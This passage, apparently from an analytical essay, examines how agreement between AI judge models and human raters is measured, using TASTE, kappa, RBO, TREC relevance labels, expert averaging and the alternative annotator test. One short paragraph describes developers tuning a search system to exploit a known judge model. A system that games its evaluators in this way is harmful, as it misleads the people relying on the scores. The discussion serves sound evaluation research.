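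There are too few pairs to show that the two figures differ. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, runs from about 67% to 85% for the first and from 70% to 91% for the second (author's calculations). Both figures may also be somewhat too high, because Baig and colleagues checked their filters against the same agreement data they then used to estimate human performance.

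### What 55 out of 92 can establish

For an agreement rate p measured on n independent pairs, the usual approximate interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Fable 5 got about 55 of 92 pairs right. That is 60%, plus or minus 10 points, so the interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. The margin would be about 5 points with 400 pairs and about 2 points with 2,400. The 10-point margin is too narrow for TASTE, because the formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but four proposals appear in ten pairs each.

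Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. A model guessing at random would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, so the description holds in a one-sided test, but the two-sided p-value is 0.08. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, at least one would have scored that well about half the time. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and guessing would produce 5.2 (author's calculations), so I would not read anything into the order of the models on this list.

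Some results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort went from low to maximum, and it showed a similar rise with effort when it scored proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% when it could see those questions. Guessing would be very unlikely to produce that score, but the score is also among the highest of many subgroup figures in the study.

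The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers looks more reliable, but it depends heavily on the four most frequent proposals. Without them, only 52 pairs remain, human agreement falls to about 70%, and Fable 5 scores 62%. A gap of about 8 points on so few pairs could easily be chance.

Idiosyncratic benchmark answers do not explain Fable 5's low score. The model could have lost marks for siding with the majority where most of the opposing researchers' simulated preferences contradicted the benchmark's answer. But counting the majority as correct instead would give it 47 out of 79, still 60% (author's calculation).

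### Scores below chance

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on three newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance. A low score has several possible causes, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a model has bad taste.

Luck is the simplest explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's low score. A score is significantly below chance on a two-sided test only if the model gets 36 or fewer of the 92 pairs right (39%). If 19 models were all guessing, the worst would score 41% or lower about two times in three (author's calculations). Gemini was also one of the least stable models. The probability it gave a proposal moved by 19 points on average when the researchers asked again.

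If a model's score stays well below 50% on many new pairs, its answers contain information about the experts' preferences. For example, if it is wrong 70% of the time, reversing its answers would make it right 70% of the time. The model must be favoring something that the experts reject, or something that often occurs with what they reject.

In TASTE, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question when they could see that question, and the average was 33%. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average rose to 47%. The average on pairs from different questions was 54% either way (author's averages). The models seem to have favoured whichever proposal answered the question better, although both they and the researchers were told to concentrate on the quality of the idea. The result is not conclusive with only 18 pairs, but changing one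 part of the prompt gives much better evidence than asking a model to explain its choices.

The wording of the task can matter even more. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's scores, and Claude Opus 5 scored 51%. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, it scored 62%. When they returned to prediction but replaced the scoring instructions with examples of the researchers' past judgements, it scored 35%, significantly below chance. The same model could appear to share the experts' taste or to reverse it on the same pairs. Models given examples often relied on crude rules based on, for example, which techniques a researcher had liked before.

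Another common problem is that a judge may favour a proposal because of its position in the prompt. A judge that always picks the first proposal gets exactly half the pairs right if it sees each pair in both orders, but it can score far below half if it sees each pair in only one order and the better proposal usually comes second. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a preference for one position would mostly have pushed scores towards 50%, not below it.

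Swapping the order of the proposals reveals this kind of bias, but repeating the same test does not. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judge models and found that one, Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly identical verdicts every time but favoured one position in 69% of comparisons. Hiding the question or rewording the task reveals a dependence on the prompt. To rule out luck, researchers need new pairs, since another run on the same 92 repeats whatever was unusual about them. If the score is still low after these checks, they can look for the feature the model favours. Baig and colleagues began this by asking five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The answers on novelty matched the experts' preferences fairly well (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) but had little relation to the models' own choices. The answers on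 importance were closely related to the models' own choices and only weakly to the experts'.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Some readers objected that neither the researchers nor the models put in enough time or effort to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about six minutes reading and scoring each proposal and four minutes discussing it. The models wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Others pointed out that only the researchers could confer with each other.

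On the second point, one of the benchmark's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion. The author still defended the decision not to simulate a discussion, arguing that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a scripted debate. The results only partly support this, because Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more effort in both versions of the test.

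More time would probably remove some of the human disagreement. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility, and careful people can go on disagreeing about those for years.

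A model can disagree with experts and still get good results, so research judgement can also be tested by outcomes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This does not conflict with the original TASTE results, because designing experiments for a set problem is a different skill from choosing the problem, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in those results.

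### What Cohen's kappa corrects

On TASTE the chance level is 50%, because there are two options and each appears equally often in each position. In other tests it can be much higher or lower. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. With chance agreement of 50%, Fable 5's 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.20, and the researchers' 77% gives about 0.55. When the two labels are used equally often, this conversion is the same as the one from pairwise agreement to tau.

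If two raters each choose A 90% of the time and B otherwise, they will agree by chance in 82% of cases (81% on A and 1% on B). Raw agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. This correction is useful when a judge could score well just by favouring the common label.

Norman and colleagues computed both figures for their 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers human experts preferred and allows ties. JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench labels one of two answers as chosen.

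| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 |

The gap on MT-Bench ranged from 34 to 41 points. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels. But if chance agreement were one third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they report.

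The treatment of ties is a more plausible explanation. The raw figure excludes comparisons the experts called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose the experts called 20% of comparisons ties and a judge never did, but matched them on 85% of the rest. Its agreement over all comparisons would be 68%, chance agreement would be 40%, and kappa would be 0.47 (author's calculation). Of the 38-point gap between the raw 85% and kappa, 17 points would come from counting the ties and 21 from correcting for chance.

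On the other two benchmarks, the gap between raw agreement and kappa mostly reflects how often the judges were wrong. When two labels are used equally often, the gap equals the share of cases the judge gets wrong. That would be 21 points on JudgeBench and 9 on RewardBench, close to the reported averages. A large gap on these benchmarks therefore doesn't mean that raw agreement was unusually misleading.

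### When kappa misleads

Kappa works badly when one label dominates. The usual RewardBench setup puts every preferred answer first, so the correct label is always A. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and kappa is 0 whether a judge is right 95% of the time or guesses. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order of the answers to get usable values.

*AdversaBench* (2026), which uses judge models to confirm that other models have failed a test, shows a milder version. Two of its judges agreed on 87% of cases but had a kappa of −0.05. One had passed 3% of the answers and the other 10%, so they would have agreed on 87% by chance. The percentages imply that they never passed the same answer. The low kappa correctly reflects that they showed no shared ability to spot the rare answers that should pass, but with so few of these, they had hardly any opportunity to show it.

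Some researchers report Gwet's AC1 instead, which assumes less chance agreement the more unevenly the labels are distributed. For the same two judges, it would be 0.85 (author's calculation). *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of whether models' advice loses sight of what the user wanted, reports an AC1 of 0.72 between two judge models. Given the published label shares, that corresponds to 83% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.55 (author's calculation). On Landis and Koch's scale, this agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. To interpret either word, readers also need the raw agreement and how often each judge used each label.

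## Search and recommendation: measures that favour the top of a list

Search engines return long lists, and most people look only at the first few results. Tau is poorly suited to such lists because it gives every rank the same weight and can compare only the items that both lists contain. If two search engines' top tens share only two pages and rank those two in the same order, tau is 1, even though the other eight pages in each list are different.

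Top-weighted measures give early ranks more influence. One of them, tau-AP, is an adaptation of tau. For each item below first place, tau-AP calculates the share of the items ranked above that item that are also above it in a reference ranking. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. If the reference order is A, B, C, D, swapping the first two items gives the same tau as swapping the last two, 0.67, but tau-AP is 0.33 for the first swap and 0.78 for the second (author's calculation). Like tau, tau-AP requires both lists to contain the same items.

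### How rank-biased overlap works

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or have only some items in common. It imagines a reader who looks at the first result and, after each result, goes on to the next with probability p, the persistence parameter. RBO is the average overlap between what this reader would have seen in the two lists:

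RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A₁ is 1 if the lists have the same first item and 0 otherwise, A₂ is the share of the first two items that the lists have in common, and so on. The weight on each depth is the probability that the reader stops there. With p = 0.9, the reader sees ten results on average, and the first three ranks carry 52% of the total weight. With p = 0.5, the reader sees two results on average, and the first three ranks carry 95% (author's calculations).

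Suppose one search engine returns pages A, B and C, and another returns B, D and A. The table uses p = 0.9.

| Depth | Pages in common | Overlap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1/2 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 3 | A, B | 2/3 | 0.081 | 0.054 |

The contributions add up to 0.099, but the weights add up to only 0.271, because the formula continues past the end of the lists. If the engines had no other pages in common further down, RBO would be 0.27. If they matched as closely as possible from the fourth result on, it would be 0.83. Most researchers want a single number, so they often extrapolate by assuming that the last observed overlap, here two thirds, continues. Two thirds of the missing 0.729 is 0.486, and adding this to 0.099 gives an RBO of 0.585 (author's calculations).

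Jaccard overlap is simpler and ignores order. It divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The two engines return four distinct pages between them and share two, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5.

### The chance level depends on the pool

Neither measure is zero for unrelated lists. If two lists draw their items at random from the same pool of N, an item in the first d places of one list has a d/N chance of being in the first d places of the other. The expected overlap at depth d is therefore d/N. Adding up the weighted overlaps for lists of k items, with extrapolation, gives

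chance level of RBO = (1 − pᵏ) / (N(1 − p))

With p = 0.9, two random orders of the same ten items have an average RBO of 0.65, and even exactly opposite orders score 0.51. Much of each score comes from the extrapolation. Both lists contain all ten items, so they overlap completely at depth ten, and the formula counts the overlap as complete at every later depth.

The chance level falls as the pool grows, because the lists are less likely to share items. The table is for two lists of ten with p = 0.9 (author's calculations).

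| Items in the pool | Chance level of RBO |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 |

An RBO of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence of similarity between two web search engines, but two orders of the same ten items cannot score that low. Dragnev estimated chance levels by simulation in *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, because RBO had no agreed reference value. The simulated averages match the formula closely. For lists of 20 from a pool of 1,000, both give 0.0088.

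Jaccard overlap depends on the pool in the same way. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) had language models rank sets of eight news articles and compared their top threes with random ones. The average Jaccard overlap was between 0.25 and 0.27, as expected by chance.

Two lists can both be good even when they overlap little. In a second experiment, Arat and Sefer compared GPT-5.4-mini with a smaller model trained for ranking. People had judged 74% of GPT's top three passages relevant and 69% of the other model's, but the two top threes had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23. This is far above the chance level of 0.02 for three passages out of 100 (author's calculation), but it means the models shared only about one of their three passages. Every query had at least five highly relevant passages, so the models could choose different ones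 and both do well.

### An RBO of 0.96 for recommended courses

*RAGEAR* (Granata, Lamazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends university courses, and uses RBO to check whether a judge model could stand in for people. It reports a normalised RBO of about 0.96 and a Jaccard overlap of 1.00 between people and the model, GPT-4.1 nano, and describes this as strong agreement.

Three recommenders each produced a list of courses for each of 20 student queries, making 60 lists. Twenty people assessed six lists each, giving 120 human assessments, two per list. The raters and the judge model scored each course from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (ideal). The raters did not rank the courses themselves, so RBO compares orders derived from the scores.

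The people and the model scored the same courses, so the chance level is high, but its exact value depends on the length of the lists and the meaning of "normalised", neither of which the study gives. The system shows students three courses, and the evaluation concentrates on the first one, three or five. "Normalised" could mean the extrapolated version, or a version that stops at the end of the list and divides by the highest score possible at that length. The table shows the chance level for each version at p = 0.9, the value used in the study (author's calculations, without ties).

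| Courses in the list | Extrapolated | Divided by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

With three courses and extrapolation, a score of 0.96 is 59% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and a completely reversed order would still score about 0.86. With ten courses and the other version, 0.96 is 93% of the way.

Ties could raise the figure further. On a six-point scale, many courses will get the same score, and common sorting methods leave tied items in their original order. If the researchers sorted the courses this way, tied courses would keep the recommender's order in both rankings and count as agreement.

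The Jaccard figure compares the sets of courses that scored at least 3. Its average was 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00, so people and the model picked the same set every time. Chance cannot explain this, because two raters who each accepted three quarters of the courses at random would agree on a whole list of three only 24% of the time (author's calculation). But if Granata and colleagues compared the model with each person separately, the two people who rated each list must also have agreed perfectly about which courses were relevant. That would be remarkable for a subjective scale, and Granata and colleagues do not report agreement between people. Anyone relying on the figure would first need to check the individual ratings.

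Granata and colleagues then used the judge model alone to compare the three recommenders on 152 queries. The first course on the list was relevant for 131 queries with the simplest recommender, 141 with the second and 145 with their own (author's calculation from the published percentages). The agreement test covered courses, not recommenders, so it does not establish that people would see the same four-query advantage for their own recommender over the second.

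### Judges who disagree can rank systems alike

Agreement on items and agreement on systems can differ greatly. The best-known evidence comes from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 1999, TREC held its first large evaluation of question-answering systems. *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, by Voorhees and Tice, reported that the human judges had legitimate differences of opinion about whether a response answered the question.

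To find out whether this mattered, the organisers made many alternative sets of verdicts, each using one judge's opinion on each question, and ranked the systems with each set. According to NIST, the mean tau was 0.963 between these rankings, and 0.956 between a single-judge ranking and the one based on reconciled verdicts. Changing the judge therefore reversed the order of only about 2% of the pairs of systems. An earlier TREC study of document search, with three independent sets of judgements for 48 topics, also found stable rankings.

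Averaging over many questions produces this stability. Suppose one system answers 60% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 50%, and a new judge reverses 10% of the verdicts at random. The expected gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, because some correct answers now count as wrong and some wrong ones as correct. Over 200 questions the random errors mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of 3 points in the gap. The new judge would put the systems in the wrong order about 0.4% of the time.

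With ten questions, the typical error would be 13 points and the order would be wrong 28% of the time. With 200 questions and a true gap of 2 points, the order would be wrong 30% of the time (author's calculations). Tau can therefore be near 1 for a group of systems of very different quality, even if the judges disagree about many answers and cannot reliably tell the best systems apart.

Averaging over questions removes only errors that don't depend on which system gave the answer. If a judge is equally generous to every system, the scores rise but the order stays the same. If a judge favours answers that one kind of system tends to give, more questions make the ranking more consistent without making it more accurate.

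### Relevance labels made by models

To compare search systems, researchers usually have people label passages as relevant or irrelevant to each query. They then score each system by how many relevant passages it returns and how high it ranks them. Labels from a language model are much cheaper. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write short programs, called ExecJudges, that label the passages for a given query. Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per query, and they then run without a language model.

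The study compared these labels, as well as labels from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two simple methods, with those of NIST's trained assessors. One method graded passages by matching keywords, and the other used a small language model to grade them by similarity of meaning. The table shows agreement on individual labels (Krippendorff's alpha) and on the ranking of 36 systems from 2019 and 59 from 2020.

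| Source of labels | Alpha, 2019 | Alpha, 2020 | System tau, 2019 | System tau, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.56 | −0.17 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| ExecJudges | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The second method agreed only weakly with people about passages but ranked the systems in much the same order as they did. Keyword matching agreed with people about passages slightly more than expected by chance, but it reversed much of the human ranking of systems. It gave the highest grades to the passages that keyword-based search systems retrieve, so its errors favoured those systems and did not average out.

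The TREC evaluation of 2025, which used questions several sentences long, shows a similar gap. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, ranked 46 search systems on 22 questions, once with NIST's labels and once with labels from a group of models. They concluded that the models could reliably replace people for comparing whole systems, but found much more variation on individual questions. In a separate task, where teams submitted automatic relevance labels on a five-point scale, the best entries matched people's labels in only 30% to 34% of cases.

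The main measure gives more credit for relevant results nearer the top of the first 30. On that measure, their published scores give a tau of about 0.92 between the two rankings of all 46 systems. The same ten systems come first in both rankings, but the models reversed 11 of the 45 pairs within those ten, so tau among them is only 0.51 (author's calculations).

Other studies found the same drop. Agichtein and colleagues report that, for every automatic method they tried, tau was lower among the ten best systems and varied from year to year. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best.

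The choice of judge matters more when there are few systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five judge models each decided up to 4,000 contests between answers from nine AI systems. Their median kappa with human votes on single contests was 0.22, and their median tau with the human ranking of the systems was 0.67. But the individual taus ranged from 0.17, which could easily arise by chance with nine items, to 0.89. A majority vote of all five reached 0.78, below the best single judge. Two cheap models matched the human votes more closely than two larger ones from Anthropic.

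### Does a high tau justify replacing people?

Some researchers have argued that model-made labels can fully replace human ones, citing high system-level correlations like those at TREC. Ian Soboroff of NIST disagreed in 2025, arguing that TREC-style evaluations should not rely on model-made labels and stressing the need for independent human assessment.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) points out that a high tau is easier to reach with many systems of varied quality. TREC has dozens of these, but developers often need to choose between a few strong systems or between two versions of one system. In the paper's experiments, judge models had difficulty detecting small but statistically significant differences in performance. They also favoured search systems that used language models to rank results. If more systems are built that way, past correlations may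 overstate how well judge models will rank new ones.

Developers can also exploit a known judge. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz demonstrated this with a TREC entry that Balog and colleagues describe. Automatic evaluation ranked it fifth, while human assessors ranked it 28th. Moving one entry 23 places barely changes tau when there are dozens of others, so a high tau does little to rule out this kind of manipulation. The ExecJudges study, which Clarke co-wrote, warns that developers could tune a search system to the published programs.

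The low tau among the best systems is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because those systems scored so closely that another group of people might also have ordered them differently. In the 2025 TREC evaluation, the human-based scores of the top ten lay between 0.63 and 0.69. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test of search in Brazilian Portuguese, ranked systems separately with each of four people's labels. With one person's labels, the system that was third in the reference ranking fell to ninth. That person's labels covered 99 fewer passages than the reference set, but another person's covered 87 fewer and produced no comparable change. On the same measure, the share of relevant results in the top ten, rankings based on model-made labels had a tau of between 0.79 and 0.87 with the reference ranking.

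Agreement between the rankings can also depend on how researchers score the systems. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which model-made labels and human labels gave similar rankings on measures that reward placing relevant results near the top, but not on two measures that only count relevant results in the top ten.

Model-made labels are probably good enough for a developer who wants to discard the weaker half of a large field of systems, provided that none was designed to score well with the model that makes the labels. The case for using these labels alone to pick the best system is much weaker. Researchers would have to show that replacing people with a model changes the order of the top systems no more than replacing one group of people with another does.

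## Management advice: comparing a model with the average of sixteen experts

A model looks better than it should when it is compared with the average of several people while those people are compared only with one another, as the students' ratings of computer code showed. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) reports a rho of 0.715 between a judge model and the average of 16 experts, and an average rho of 0.158 between two experts. The model seems to agree with the experts four and a half times as well as they agree with each other, but on a like-for-like comparison the factor is about two.

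### Sixteen managers and a model score the same advice

Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested whether a language model gives better business advice after someone clears up the ambiguities in the question. They wrote 30 scenarios in three versions each, from ambiguous to clear, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on all 90. In one scenario, users are becoming emotionally dependent on a company's AI companion, and the company must choose between rapid expansion, slower growth with safeguards, and a medical product under clinical oversight.

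Questions like this have no agreed right answer, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the advice from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it kept to the constraints in the question, whether an experienced executive would agree with it, whether a manager could act on it, and how well it justified its choice. To check Claude's scores, 16 practising managers scored the advice for ten scenarios on the same criteria, which gave 40 scores from Claude and 40 from each manager.

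| Criterion | Managers' average | Claude's average | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint adherence | 4.66 | 3.20 | 0.90 |
| Actionability | 4.61 | 4.10 | 0.53 |
| Agreement | 4.59 | 3.50 | 0.70 |
| Justification quality | 4.45 | 3.30 | 0.92 |

The managers' scores were close to the maximum, and Claude's were about a point lower. Claude came within one point of the managers' average in 57.5% of cases, which the study calls acceptable. A judge that gave every case a 4 would have come that close in at least 80% of cases, because the managers' overall average was 4.58 and so at most eight of their 40 averages could be below 3 (author's calculation).

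Claude's severity matters for the study's main finding. Its average score for constraint adherence rose from 3.15 for the ambiguous questions to 4.53 for the clear ones. The managers' average for these ten answers was 4.66, only 0.34 below the maximum, so they could have recorded a similar rise only if they had scored the ambiguous versions much lower.

Chance alone could explain the weak result for actionability, a rho of 0.53, because with only ten answers the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.87 (author's calculation). The study attributes the result to scores near the maximum, but the managers scored constraint adherence even higher, and rho there was 0.90.

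Across all 40 scores, Claude had a rho of 0.715 and a tau of 0.606 with the managers' average. The 120 pairs of managers had an average rho of 0.158, with pairs ranging from −0.24 to 0.88. Ozturk Birim and colleagues concluded that Claude aligns with the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any one expert aligns with another. This overstates their results, because at least one pair of managers had a higher rho than Claude had with the average.

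### How much easier an average is to match

Suppose we rescale each manager's 40 scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and any two managers' scores have a correlation of 0.158. Shared opinions then account for 16% of the variance in one manager's scores, and individual tastes and mistakes account for the other 84%. Averaging the scores of 16 managers cuts the individual variance to a sixteenth and leaves the shared variance unchanged, so shared opinions account for 75% of the variance in the average (author's calculation).

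The standard deviation of the average shows how much this raises a correlation. The sum of m rescaled scores has a variance of m + m(m − 1)r, where r is the average correlation between two raters. This is because there are m variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances that average r. Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², so

standard deviation of the average = √( (1 + (m − 1)r) / m )

The standard deviation of the 16 managers' average is √((1 + 15 × 0.158) / 16), or 0.46. A model's correlation with the average is its mean correlation with a single manager divided by this standard deviation. Claude's correlation of 0.715 with the average therefore corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.715 × 0.46 = 0.33 with a single manager.

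Converting the managers' figure of 0.158 in the other direction gives the agreement expected between one manager and the average of the other 15. This leave-one-out baseline is 0.158 / √((1 + 14 × 0.158) / 15), or 0.34. The manager has to be left out because including their own scores in the average would raise the figure to 0.46.

The table puts both on the same footing (author's calculations from the published correlations).

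| Compared with | A typical manager | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| One other manager | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| The average of 15 other managers | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The average of very many similar managers | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Claude's figure is about twice the manager's in every row. The study compared the manager's figure from the first row with a figure for Claude that belongs with the second. Claude would order two scores the same way as a given manager about 61% of the time, and another manager would do so about 55% of the time (author's calculation, ignoring ties and assuming roughly normal scores).

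The formula behind these figures gives every manager equal weight, while an average of raw scores gives more weight to managers who used more of the scale. The formula also treats rho as an ordinary correlation and assumes that the managers are similar enough for one average correlation to describe them. The correlations between pairs of managers varied widely, which suggests that the managers were not very similar, so the second decimal place means little. Anyone with the individual scores could compute the leave-one-out figure directly.

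For the nine students who rated the readability of computer code, the formula does correctly predict the leave-one-out figure of 0.40 from their agreement of 0.23 with each other (author's calculation). However, that study used alpha and medians instead of correlations and means.

Averaging makes the most difference when people disagree. With 16 raters, it multiplies a model's correlation by 2.2 if the raters correlate with each other at 0.158, by 1.4 if they correlate at 0.5, and by only 1.1 if they correlate at 0.8 (author's calculations). The unfair comparison therefore favours a model most on questions with no agreed right answer.

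### Ceilings and corrected correlations

Even a judge that knew exactly what managers in general think would not match the average of these 16 perfectly, because that average still contains some individual variation. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much of the average is shared opinion, a quantity known as its reliability:

reliability = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The reliability for the managers is 0.75. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, explains that the ceiling on a judge's correlation with their average is the square root of the reliability, which here is 0.87. Correcting for unreliability means dividing Claude's 0.715 by 0.87, which gives 0.83, an estimate of its correlation with the average of very many similar managers.

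Some studies use a lower ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), for example, treats the reliability itself as the upper bound, which would be 0.75 for the managers. Under the usual assumptions this bound is too low, and a good judge could legitimately exceed it.

The ceiling for agreement with a group's average is also much higher than a typical person's agreement with it. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the fluency of language learners. The ceiling against their average was 0.99, but the estimate for a single rater was 0.62. A model at 0.70 would beat a typical rater but still be far from matching the group's opinion.

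The correction can also remove a model's advantage completely. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and the estimated correlation between two people's ratings was 0.138. The model's correlation with the average rating was 0.262, nearly twice as high. Correcting for unreliability raises the model's figure to 0.355, but a typical person would reach 0.37 on the same basis (author's calculation). The model was therefore about as good as one person, although the raw figures, like those for the managers, make it look much better.

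About 11 managers' scores would have to be averaged to do as well as Claude. "Twice as good as one manager" and "as good as eleven managers" describe the same correlation, so either can mislead on its own. The estimate of 11 is very imprecise. If the 40 scores were independent, the 95% interval for Claude's 0.715 would run from 0.52 to 0.84, which corresponds to anything from three managers to about 80 (author's calculations). The true uncertainty is greater because the scores come from only ten answers.

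### Counselling emails: comparing individuals with individuals

A simpler solution is to compare the raters in pairs. In *From "Help" to Helpful*, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) had eleven language models write short subject lines for 23 German counselling emails. Five counsellors and four OpenAI models sorted the subject lines into good, fair and poor, then ranked them within each group.

Measured by average tau, the models agreed with a counsellor as closely as another counsellor did, at 0.54 in both cases. Two models agreed more closely with each other, at 0.68.

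The method used for the managers would have made the models look better than the counsellors when they were not. On the three quality grades, the average rho between two counsellors was 0.69, the same as between a counsellor and a model. Comparing a model with the average of the five counsellors would have given about 0.80 (author's calculation), which would then have been compared with the 0.69 between counsellors.

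All these figures are probably too high, because Steigerwald and Albrecht kept only the 137 of 253 subject lines on which at least six of the nine assessors had chosen the same grade. They did this to bring Krippendorff's alpha above 0.667, a common threshold for reliable data. The filter removed many of the cases where an assessor's own judgement mattered most. It may also have favoured the models, because when all four chose the same grade, only two of the five counsellors had to agree with them for the subject line to be kept.

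Han and colleagues also compared individuals when they tested judge models on chatbot answers. They averaged each model's kappa with three experts and compared it with the experts' average kappa with each other, 0.801. They called 23 models "human-like" because they were within one standard deviation of the human figure. They called four more "super-consistent" because they agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed among themselves. This higher agreement could reflect reliability or oversimplified judgements. Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation used to separate the two labels is very uncertain.

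It helps if studies give each comparison its own name. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) uses separate symbols for the correlation between two people, between the model and one person, and between the model and the average.

### The alternative annotator test

Agreement figures don't say how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out idea into a test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people who have scored the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It works as follows:

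1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how far that person's score is from the scores of the others, and how far the model's score is from them.
2. Count the share of items on which the model is at least as close to the others as the person is, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers, because experts are expensive and a cheap substitute for them is worth more.
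4. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three managers rate an answer 5, 4 and 4, and the model rates it 4. The model is closer than the first manager to the other two managers, who both gave 4, so the answer counts for the model in that comparison. The model and the second manager are equally close to the other two, who gave 5 and 4, so the answer counts for both.

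Because of the allowance, a model can pass even if it does worse than a person. For example, if the model is at least as close on 70% of items and an expert on 80%, the gap is smaller than the 0.2 allowance, so the model can still win if there are enough items.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all since superseded, on ten sets of human data. With basic prompts, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. With the best prompting method, at least one model passed on nine of the ten sets.

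On SummEval, people gave the maximum score of 5 for consistency in 89% of cases. Mistral-v3 passed on that criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, although its overall correlation with people on SummEval was only 0.12. With the managers' scores, Claude would probably fail the standard test because it marked about a point too low, while a judge that gave every answer a 5 might do well. Calderon and colleagues suggest converting scores to ranks if only the order matters, which would remove Claude's disadvantage.

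### Swapping one rating for the model's

The original test requires the same people to score every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that needs only three ratings per item, from any three people. The test replaces one of the three ratings with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if any fall in alpha is significantly smaller than 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the alpha of the human ratings. This limit is 0.02 when the human alpha is 0.8, and 0.08 when it is 0.2.

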